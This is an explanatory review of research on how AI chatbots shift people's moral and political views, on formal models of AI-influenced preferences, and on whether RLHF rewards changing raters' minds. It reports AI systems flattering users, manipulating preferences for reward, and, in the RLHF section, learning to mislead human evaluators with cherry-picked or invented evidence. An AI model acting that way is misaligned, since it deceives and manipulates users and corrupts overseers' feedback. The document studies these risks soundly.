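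This is evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgements, but the design has a weakness. Keswani and colleagues showed that such judgements vary over time, so an unusually high rating will tend to be lower the next time, and an unusually low one higher, even without any persuasion. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is also the direction of this drift. The neutral conversations don't fully control for it, because their ratings started near the middle on average, where upward and downward drift could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but a version that sometimes pushed people towards the extremes would be more convincing.

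They also say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the ratings at the follow-up were not statistically significantly different from those straight after the conversation, so it is safer to say only that the effect lasted.

It is harder to tell whether the participants' *values* changed, because they rated the same acts each time. Someone who talks about the manager with a chatbot may come to imagine family pressure or a desperate relative, and judge the manager less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before. A test of values would need new cases, to see whether the person had become more lenient about favouritism in general. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers also did not shift consistently, which is a little surprising if their standards had changed. Teng and colleagues reply that their chatbot targeted immorality ratings, and that punishment is a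 separate kind of judgement.

Chatbots may affect moral conduct even when they aren't instructed to persuade. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues on sycophantic AI, which flatters users and takes their side. In that study, sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and increased their trust in the AI. A sycophantic chatbot is closer to what people ordinarily use than one with secret instructions. But a man who feels less inclined to apologise to his brother after a flattering conversation may have changed his view of their quarrel while still believing that people should apologise when they are wrong.

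### How AI compares with people and other media

If AI influenced people no more than a persuasive neighbour does, anyone making the circularity objection would need to explain why AI is special. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between AI and human persuasion. In the study, 900 Americans took part in ten-minute online debates, against either another participant or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received basic facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and political affiliation.

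Excluding ties, GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues quote the figure without mentioning that ties were excluded, which makes the advantage sound larger than it was. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 did about as well as the humans. On the topics people felt most strongly about, even the version with personal facts had no statistically significant advantage.

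It is also unclear how much the personal facts helped. The original paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with them than without, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The human opponents were not professional persuaders. They had a few minutes for each stage and argued for sides the researchers assigned at random.

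AI looks persuasive compared with mass media. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, cited by Salvi and colleagues, found across 59 randomised experiments that political advertisements have small effects whatever their message or audience. But a conversation with a chatbot also gives people more time and lets them answer back, so the comparison is not only between a machine and a human. In one part of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, some participants talked to a chatbot while others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. Any difference between these groups could come from the format.

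The contrast is sharper for conspiracy theories. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a review of earlier methods, found that most of the successful attempts to prime people, for example to think more analytically, had small or very small effects. Priming people to resist persuasion worked better, with a *d* of 0.3 to 0.56. For conversations with an AI, Costello, Pennycook and Rand originally reported effects of 1.15 and 0.79, and 0.53 in a further sample of less attentive people. Their AI could respond to the evidence each person gave, which a standard leaflet cannot do. A well-informed human given the same eight minutes might have done as well.

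### How long the changes last

The experiments differ a great deal in how long they waited before measuring again.

| What moved | Experiment | Last measured | How much of the change remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of social media | Jakesch and colleagues | same session | not tested |
| Opinions on US issues | Salvi and colleagues | just after the debate | not tested |
| Opinions on UK politics | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | one month | 36–42% |
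| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues | two months | no significant loss |
| Judgement of faces | Glickman and Sharot | same session | not tested |
| Ratings of immoral acts | Teng and colleagues | about two weeks | no significant loss |

The evidence for durable change is strongest for factual beliefs. Political opinions drift partway back, so a 10-point shift would shrink to about 4 points after a month. Only one small study covers moral judgements, and in it Teng and colleagues infer durable change in the values behind those judgements. They note that shifts caused by conformity with other people typically fade within about three days, so their result would be remarkable if it held up in a larger sample.

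The circularity objection may require only that AI changes people's beliefs, since people judge an AI using their beliefs as well as their values. The claim that AI changes what people ultimately care about needs more evidence than these experiments provide.

All the follow-ups in the table came after a single session or a few conversations. Someone who consults an assistant every day could accumulate many small shifts, or their views could stop changing after the first few. Glickman and Sharot found that the bias grew with repeated exposure, but only within one experiment. Most of the chatbots also had instructions to push a particular view, and ordinary assistants usually don't.

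Paid participants may also behave differently from ordinary users. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which used a chatbot to correct people's assumptions about their political opponents, points out that committed partisans might never choose to talk to one. Participants may also guess what the researchers want to find, especially if the comparison group only fills in a survey. The paper cites evidence that telling people an experiment's purpose hardly changes the results, which makes this less of a concern, but it still recommends field experiments in everyday settings.

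Records of real conversations cover longer periods. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on long-term use, they can show how people's views and language change under natural conditions, but they weren't designed to show what caused those changes. If heavy users of an assistant come to share its opinions, the assistant may have persuaded them, or people who already agreed with it may have used it more. Companies also own much of the data.

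A better test would give an AI assistant to a random half of a large group for a year, then compare the two halves' moral judgements on new cases. It would need repeated measurements to account for the changes that Keswani and colleagues found without any AI influence. The other half would have to be willing to go without AI for the year, and AI could still influence them indirectly because their friends, colleagues and newspapers would probably still be using it.

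## If the AI can change a person's preferences, which preferences should count?

If the year-long experiment were run and showed that an assistant had changed people's values, a developer who wanted the next version to serve those people would still have to choose between what they valued in January and what they valued in December. The developer could not settle that choice by collecting more data.

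*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll and colleagues, formalises the problem. It begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant may have caused this change. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it could have learned that easing her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

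### One scoring rule for each state of mind

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the world is in some state and the AI takes an action. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function scores the step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function stays the same throughout, like the points system of a video game.

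A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds the person to this picture. It keeps track of their cognitive state, which is everything about them at a given time that affects how they evaluate what the AI does, including beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. In symbols, a DR-MDP consists of:

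- a set $S$ of states of the world
- a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states, each written $\theta$
- a set $A$ of actions the AI can take
- a transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person
- a reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ for each $\theta$, which gives the score that someone in cognitive state $\theta$ would assign to a step.

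The reward function a person has in one cognitive state can also score steps that happen while they are in another. For example, a sober man can say how he would like his friends to treat him when he is drunk, and he may say something different once he is drunk.

A single reward function could take the person's cognitive state as an input, like any other fact about the world, but whoever wrote it would have to decide whose scores to use: the sober man's, the drunk man's or some mixture. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has decided, an ordinary MDP can express the same problem. The new formalism is useful because it makes that decision visible, even though it isn't needed to compute the answer.

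Economists mostly avoided deciding which preferences should count by assuming that tastes don't change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that explanations based on changing tastes tended to be ad hoc, and that differences in people's circumstances explained behaviour better. Assuming fixed tastes may be a reasonable simplification for studying the price of coffee, but a model that does so can't represent an AI's effect on its users' tastes.

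### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. His scores depend on his outlook:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original standards | 10 | −100 |
| By his standards once converted | −100 | 100 |

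(Two of these scores come from a second example with the same mathematics, described below.)

By Bob's original standards, the best policy is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist. This policy scores 100 over ten steps, while showing them every time scores −1,000. By his standards as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is always to show them, which scores 1,000 over ten steps, while doing nothing scores −1,000.

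Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Let $H$ be the horizon, the number of steps the AI takes into account, and let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total score of policy $\pi$ over those steps by the standards of cognitive state $\theta$. Normative ambiguity means that no policy $\pi$ satisfies

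$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every policy } \pi' \text{ and every } \theta \in \Theta$$

One natural way to choose is to score each step by the standards Bob has at that step, and add up the scores. This is the real-time reward objective:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because Bob still has his original standards when he sees it. Each later one earns 100.

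| Number of steps | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, the AI does better by converting Bob. (One of the paper's appendix tables puts the change at the second step, which doesn't fit these scores.) Bob objected beforehand, but the rule counted his objection only once.

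To compare Bob with how he would have developed without the AI, Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the AI does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if the probabilities of their possible sequences of cognitive states differ from those under inaction:

$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

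By this definition, preventing a change counts as influence, just as causing one does. If Bob's brother-in-law were about to convert him, an AI that talked Bob out of converting would be influencing him.

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. Real-time reward creates one in Bob's case whenever the horizon is at least three steps. This definition doesn't depend on what the AI is trying to do. If developers rewarded an AI only for acting as randomly as possible, and random actions happened to change people's minds, that objective would also create an influence incentive. Under earlier definitions by Tom Everitt and colleagues, this influence would count as an accidental side effect. The broader definition is further from the everyday meaning of "incentive", but it covers cases in which the AI changes a person even though nobody gains from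 the change.

### The same numbers can tell a better story

Most readers will want the AI to leave Bob alone. In a contrasting case, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which would give her energy. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she applies these scores even to times when she is tired.

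Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's and differs only in what the words mean. Yet nudging her seems much more defensible than converting him, though some people will think that the trainer should respect her wish for a quiet evening. A rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't give the right answer in both if Bob should stay as he is and Diana should be nudged.

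One objection is that the numbers leave out whatever makes the cases different, and that a better model would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete, but doubt that developers could ever get everything relevant into the scores. The objection works better for Bob than for Diana. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, so a developer could score Bob's steps by what he would think of them if he had correct beliefs, and the reason to convert him would probably disappear. Diana's preferences can change with her energy even if her factual beliefs stay the same, so this correction may not help in her case.

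Defenders of real-time reward could also say that the example understates how much Bob minds. If he would really hate to be a conspiracy theorist for the next nine steps, he should score the first exposure at −1,000, and then converting him would no longer produce a higher total reward. But the converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and the two could keep escalating without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

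Adding scores across cognitive states also assumes that a point means the same thing in each of them. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which this goes badly wrong, and their scores would fit the following story. An AI can put a woman in a cheerful mood, in which she scores everything 20 points higher than usual. In her normal mood, she gives being left alone 5 points and being cheered up 0. In the cheerful mood, she gives them 25 and 20. She would rather be left alone in either mood, so there is no normative ambiguity. But over ten steps, the total real-time reward is 50 points for leaving her alone and 180 for cheering her up every time, so an AI that maximizes this total would override a preference she has throughout.

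### The reluctant poet

If the trouble comes from counting opinions that the AI has changed, an obvious remedy is to count only the original ones. The initial reward objective scores every step by the standards the person had at the beginning:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

This protects Bob. The AI gains nothing from his later approval, so it never shows him a conspiracy theory.

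It does not protect Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike that life.

The best policy by Derek's initial standards is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will then score each step at −10. If those standards gave each step as a poet a score of 10, the assistant would count about 1,000 points over a hundred steps, while Derek, asked at the time, would report about −1,000. Carroll and colleagues point out that the gap can be arbitrarily large because the objective doesn't depend on what he thinks later.

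The assistant gets no credit for changing Derek's mind, but it still does so, because the life he asked for changes him. Ignoring his later opinions doesn't prevent that change, and it leaves the assistant with no reason to stop.

The first push may have been fine, since Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway. People who train for marathons make similar choices. An assistant that keeps pushing for years after he has had enough is harder to defend.

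Initial reward can also keep people where they are. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first meets him, the best policy by his initial standards is to keep showing him conspiracy theories for ever, and to convert him again if he drifts back to his old outlook. This is lock-in, where the AI keeps someone at values they would otherwise have revised. Asking Bob for his preferences again every month may not free him, because he will sincerely ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues give the more realistic case of a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them himself.

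### Eight rules and what each one costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Most of them add up scores in the same way and differ only in which cognitive state $\theta$ they use to assign the scores.

| Objective | Rule | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Score each step by the person's standards at that step, $\theta_t$ | The person living through a moment judges it | Converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
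| Final reward | Score every step by their standards at the end, $\theta_H$ | People often judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even when there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Score every step by their standards at the start, $\theta_0$ | The AI gains nothing from changing their later opinions | Makes Derek unhappy; can lock people in |
| Natural shifts reward | Score each step by the standards they would probably have had by then without the AI | People can develop in their own way | Still pushes Derek; gives up on helping people improve on their natural development |
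| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise real-time reward, using only policies that don't influence the person | Rules out influence completely | Often leaves the AI little or nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Maximise the current step's score by current standards, ignoring the future | The AI can't plan to win future approval | Still pushes Derek; makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Score every step by one chosen set of standards, $\theta^*$ | Works well if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose; can still move the person away from $\theta^*$ |
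| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | Choose an efficient policy that is at least as good as inaction by every reachable set of standards | Leaves the person no worse off by any of their standards | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to influence people. Bob's one exposure to conspiracy theories now has a reward of 100 instead of −100, because he judges it after it has converted him. For Derek, the best policy is to push him towards poetry at every step except the last. Stopping then presumably lets his old ambition return in time for him to look back on his career with approval.

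Natural shifts reward seems like a sensible compromise between the initial and real-time rules, but it would have the assistant push Derek. The rule counts the preferences a person would have had without the AI, so the AI doesn't hold people to tastes they would have outgrown anyway. Left to himself, though, Derek would never have tried being a poet and so would never have gone off the idea. His standards would have stayed ambitious throughout.

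Privileged reward covers proposals to serve what people would want if they were better informed or free of bias. These true preferences might not change at all, which would avoid the problem, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could identify them, even if they exist. Developers would need either a method that infers what people truly want from their biased and inconsistent feedback, or a way to put people in an ideal state of mind before asking them. The AI might also influence the idealised standard. If the developers chose Derek's ambition as the correct standard, the assistant would push him into poetry as before.

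ParetoUD is one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, and it asks for less. It doesn't try to say which preferences are right, or to prevent influence. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if its expected total is at least as high as that of inaction by the standards of every cognitive state:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

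Inaction always passes this test, so the rule also requires the AI to choose a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass. This means that no other passing policy does better by one set of standards without doing worse by another. The rule compares scores only within a cognitive state, so an AI following it would leave the woman in the cheerful-mood case alone.

ParetoUD does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI can steer Taylor towards either career or leave Taylor undecided. Taylor would rate staying undecided as the worst of the three outcomes, both now and after becoming a cook or a teacher. ParetoUD therefore requires the AI to steer Taylor into one of the careers, but doesn't specify which. This is similar to the case of the man who will love climbing or pottery depending on where his assistant starts him. ParetoUD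 can show that either hobby is better than none, but the choice between them stays arbitrary.

The rule forbids every policy that ever shows Bob conspiracy theories, because showing them even once in three steps lowers the total by his original standards from 30 to −80. The same scores rule out nudging Diana.

Together, the three cases show the trade-off. ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward do not influence Bob, Diana or Derek. Initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward leave Bob alone but push Derek into poetry. Real-time reward converts Bob but leaves Derek alone, and final reward converts Bob and pushes Derek into poetry. Apart from privileged reward with the right choice of $\theta^*$, only real-time and final reward get Diana off the couch, and they do so by the same calculation that converts Bob.

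### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

Converting Bob brings a gain only from the third step, so one possible fix is to build an AI that looks no more than two steps ahead. A theorem in the paper gives some support to the worry about long horizons. It concerns a finite DR-MDP in which nothing is random and the person has two possible cognitive states. The person starts in one state and enters the other only if the AI takes a particular influence action, and they can't go back.

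Let $\bar{r}$ be the average real-time reward per step in the very long run. The theorem's condition is that some policy $\pi$ achieves a higher average once the person has changed than any policy in $\Pi_0$, the set of policies that never change them:

$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{changed}}) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\text{original}}) > \epsilon$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state of the world, $s'$ is its state just after the influence action, and $\epsilon$ is a positive number, however small. If this condition holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough (Theorem 1).

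The proof works because changing someone causes a limited loss, while the benefit keeps growing. If changing a user's taste meant annoying her by 500 points in total, and her new taste gave the assistant one extra point a day, the assistant would come out ahead after 500 days. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he reverts when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is similar. Converting him leaves the AI 110 points behind after the first step, and it gains 90 points on each later step.

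The theorem covers only real-time reward, and only people whom influence would make easier to satisfy in the long run. Still, an assistant that someone uses every day for years has many steps in which to make up for any reward it loses by influencing them.

Shortening the horizon can help in two ways. An AI that never looks ten steps ahead in training can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps, and influence that is possible may not have time to increase the AI's reward. But a short horizon can also hide the later harm from influence. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a recommender system can offer a user ordinary news or clickbait. She responds better to clickbait at first, but then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and responds less well to everything. A system that considers only the next click chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead takes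 the later decline into account and chooses news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A longer horizon may make other strategies worthwhile, such as getting users addicted. A medium-length horizon isn't necessarily safe either. In another of the paper's constructed examples, leaving the person alone earns one point a step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually going negative. Influencing them earns more in total only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps.

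Developers may also have trouble telling how far ahead a system effectively looks. In 2016, YouTube's recommender looked short-sighted because it picked one video at a time, based on a prediction of how much longer the user would watch in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will converge on the policy that one planning for the whole session would have chosen.

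### How much the eight failures prove

The cases of Bob, Derek and the others show that an objective can fail, which is enough to refute a claim that it is always safe. They don't show how often it fails with real people. An objective that fails in Derek's case may work well for someone who wants help with a tax return.

Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows every reward function and how its actions will change the person. Real developers would have to learn all this from data. But the assumption strengthens the negative result, because choosing between rules is difficult even with this knowledge.

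The inaction baseline causes more trouble. For an assistant that waits for requests, doing nothing has a fairly clear meaning. For a social media feed, the baseline might be chronological posts, random posts or no platform at all, and researchers have used each of these. The choice affects what ParetoUD allows, because a feed that leaves users better off than having no platform may still leave them worse off than a chronological feed.

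None of this shows that alignment is impossible. In an earlier abstract of *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues called the current approach to alignment "ill-posed" because it doesn't settle which preferences should count or what influence is acceptable. In the published abstract, they say only that a straightforward solution may not exist, and in the paper they describe themselves as cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose preferences change without having a theory of how to do it, and societies hold elections even though theorems show that no voting system has every property we might want. An AI may likewise be able to make acceptable trade-offs without an objective that is right in every case.

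The mathematics of choice alone can't determine what would make a trade-off acceptable. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, expected utility theory describes how to act on our preferences and requires them to be consistent, but beyond that it doesn't specify where they should come from. Bob's preferences are perfectly consistent both before and after his conversion.

Kanwal and Tran build on the DR-MDP in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that ParetoUD's tendency to recommend inaction shows that requiring robustness makes alignment trivial unless we can also evaluate changes in preferences. They want an AI to be aligned partly with how people's evaluations develop. This mostly adds to Carroll and colleagues' argument, since the 2024 paper also concludes that developers can't avoid judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

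Such judgements could come from the person's own view of how they would like to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, had already called for research on these "preference-change preferences", and on the difference between permissible change and manipulation. A DR-MDP can't express preference-change preferences directly, because its reward functions score what happens at each step, not the move from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the DR-MDP so that it can.

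Bob's and Diana's cases might then differ. Diana can resent the nudge and still be glad to become someone who exercises, while Bob objects both to the conspiracy theories and to becoming someone who enjoys them. This distinction only works if people's views about how they want to change stay the same while their other preferences change. The economist David George argued in 2001 that they usually do, but an assistant that talks to Diana every day might be able to change both her preferences and her views about how she wants to change.

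## Does training on human feedback reward changing people's minds?

An assistant that could change Diana's preferences won't necessarily do so. It mostly learns whatever raises its score in training. A person might give an answer a high score because it is good, because it is sycophantic and agrees with what they already think, or because it changes what they think, so that they approve of something they would otherwise have marked down.

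Much of the evidence that critics cite against RLHF concerns sycophancy, where the AI adapts its answers to the person's existing views. The circularity objection depends on the AI changing those views, so evidence of sycophancy doesn't by itself show that training rewards persuasion. The two can occur together, since flattery may make someone surer of a view.

### Three loops

"Training on human feedback" covers three different loops. In the rater loop, the AI writes an answer that sways the person paid to judge it. In the user loop, developers train the AI on the reactions of the people it talks to, perhaps over many conversations. In the public loop, a released model changes what people in general believe and like, and developers later draw raters and training text from those people.

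| Loop | What stays fixed | What moves | Incentive to change people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | the reward model, during a training run | the AI, and the rater's view of an answer while reading it | real but narrow: the change need only last until the rater clicks |
| User | only the rule that a thumbs-up is good and a thumbs-down is bad | the AI, and the user's beliefs, moods and habits | strongest: the AI can see whom it is talking to, and later reactions may count |
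| Public | each model, once released | the people who supply the next ratings and text | weak or absent, unless developers train or select models on long-run measures |

### What freezing the reward model achieves

In standard RLHF, engineers freeze the reward model before optimisation starts, so nothing the AI writes during training can change how the reward model scores an answer. A single training run therefore has a definite target, which is the one best model given the scores, the starting model and the penalty for drifting from it.

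But the frozen scores record what raters chose *after* reading the answers. Suppose a man with a yellowing houseplant says it obviously needs more water, but he has actually been overwatering it. One answer agrees with him and another corrects him. If 60% of raters choose the agreeable answer, perhaps because they share his belief or like its tone, the reward model will score it about 0.41 points higher. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the trained model will give the agreeable one 98% of the time. Freezing the reward model preserved the raters' mistake, and optimisation amplified it, as in the mortgage example.

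Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\pi^*$ be the best model under the training objective. In the notation used earlier for RLHF, the change in how often the model agrees is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

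The denominator is always positive, so the change has the same sign as the covariance in the numerator. Training therefore makes agreement more common exactly when agreement is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's answers.

How much training amplifies agreement depends on the starting model. If that model agreed with the plant owner only once in 10,000 answers, the same scores would raise the rate to only about 0.6%. Strong optimisation also gives extra weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if the average agreeable answer scores lower than the average correction. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this shifted the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

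The theorem holds for any behaviour that someone can mark in an answer. If $g$ marked persuasive fallacies, the same formula would give the conditions under which training makes them more common.

### Which objective does each method resemble?

Carroll and colleagues' *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* matches common training methods to the objectives it compares. Which objective a method matches depends on whose judgement the training uses and when that person gives it.

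| Method | Who judges, and when | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender system trained by reinforcement learning on clicks | the user, at each step | real-time reward |
| RLHF, with each word counted as a step | a rater, after reading the whole answer | final reward |
| RLHF, with each reply counted as a step | a rater, once per reply | myopic reward |
| Reward model learned once, then used to train for long conversations | the user, as they were at the start | initial reward |

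A recommender system is rewarded when a person clicks, and its earlier recommendations may already have changed that person. In RLHF, the rater's opinion can shift with every word of an answer, and the rater judges the answer at the end. If the first paragraph wins the rater over, they will judge the rest more sympathetically. This is why Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to final reward, the rule under which converting Bob was rewarded even in a single step.

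The comparison requires each rater to return to the same starting state before the next answer, and Carroll and colleagues admit that it stretches the idea of preference change. It works much better for beliefs than for values. If a rater wrongly believes for three minutes that an answer is correct, her cognitive state has changed in the way that matters, because her rating depends on that belief. If she also cared less about accuracy for the rest of her life, the AI would get no further reward for it, because her part in the training is over. Ordinary RLHF therefore gives an AI a reason to mislead raters briefly, which is bad enough, but no comparable reason to change their values permanently.

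Real ratings are also messier than the table suggests, because they come from many people in many moods and the reward model's training doesn't separate them by person or mood. Carroll and colleagues argue that the result is then closest to privileged reward, with a mixture of standards that nobody chose. They cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, RLHF combines people's preferences as the Borda count does, a voting rule that awards points by rank. So RLHF may have a mathematically definite target that no actual person would recognise as their own.

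### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on the rater loop. The researchers used RLHF to train a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge whether the answers were right. The evaluators had up to three minutes for each judgement and earned $3 if it was correct and $1.50 if not.

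One version of the training used a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers to their own questions. This raised the evaluators' approval rate for the model's answers by 9.4 percentage points, but the model's accuracy hardly improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to cherry-pick and invent supporting evidence, and to write consistent arguments with subtle flaws.

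Nobody had tried to teach the model to mislead people, but the tricks that raised an automatic score also worked on human evaluators whose votes had not trained the reward model.

Wen and colleagues showed that the trained model's mistakes are harder to spot. They describe this as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate, which is a broader claim than their data support, since nobody tested whether the evaluators were worse judges the following day. The three-minute limit probably mattered too, as someone with an hour to read the passage would catch more. The model also had only 7 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the much stronger models in use now.

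### How firmly do raters hold their preferences?

It would be harder for an answer to change raters' minds if they had settled preferences before reading it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether they do with a choice blindness experiment. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair. Four times, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They objected in only 18 of the 200 cases.

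One participant chose a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the answer they had rejected, which describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The headline figure, that 91% of swaps went undetected, overstates how easily raters were swayed. In 69 cases, people's justifications matched the answer they had originally picked, as if they remembered it without noticing the switch. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match either answer, and only 42 clearly drew on the content of the swapped answer. The page also showed only one answer, while real rating systems often keep both in view.

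This experiment can't show that training exploits choice blindness, because no AI in it was trying to persuade anyone. It does suggest that many ratings of unfamiliar text rest on loosely held preferences. An answer can easily shift such preferences, which supports the circularity objection. But the objection is weaker if a rater had no firm view about two explanations of Lucifer, because there was less for the AI to override.

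Wu also measured how easily developers would notice bad ratings. He swapped a share of the labels at random in a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the models' accuracy at predicting raters' choices by 0.9 points. Halving the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers required swapping 16% of the labels for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one.

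Persuasion might be harder still to detect. Random swaps in preference labels bring reward scores closer together, but a misleading style that persuades most raters raises the scores of answers that use it. A reward model trained on persuaded raters' choices could then predict the choices of other persuaded raters very accurately, so the usual test of accuracy would miss the problem.

### Where sycophancy comes from

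The standard explanation for sycophancy is that human ratings cause it. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants were sycophantic, and that both people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. Many later researchers repeat this explanation, but few have checked whether the models were already sycophantic before preference training.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using the copies their developers had released after each stage of training. The stage before preference training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. After that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

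This is strong evidence against the simple story, but the results of Yang and colleagues may understate the effect of full RLHF. The three models learned from preferences through direct preference optimisation or a related method, which uses a fixed set of comparisons. In full RLHF, the model keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them, so the model has more chances to find new ways to please.

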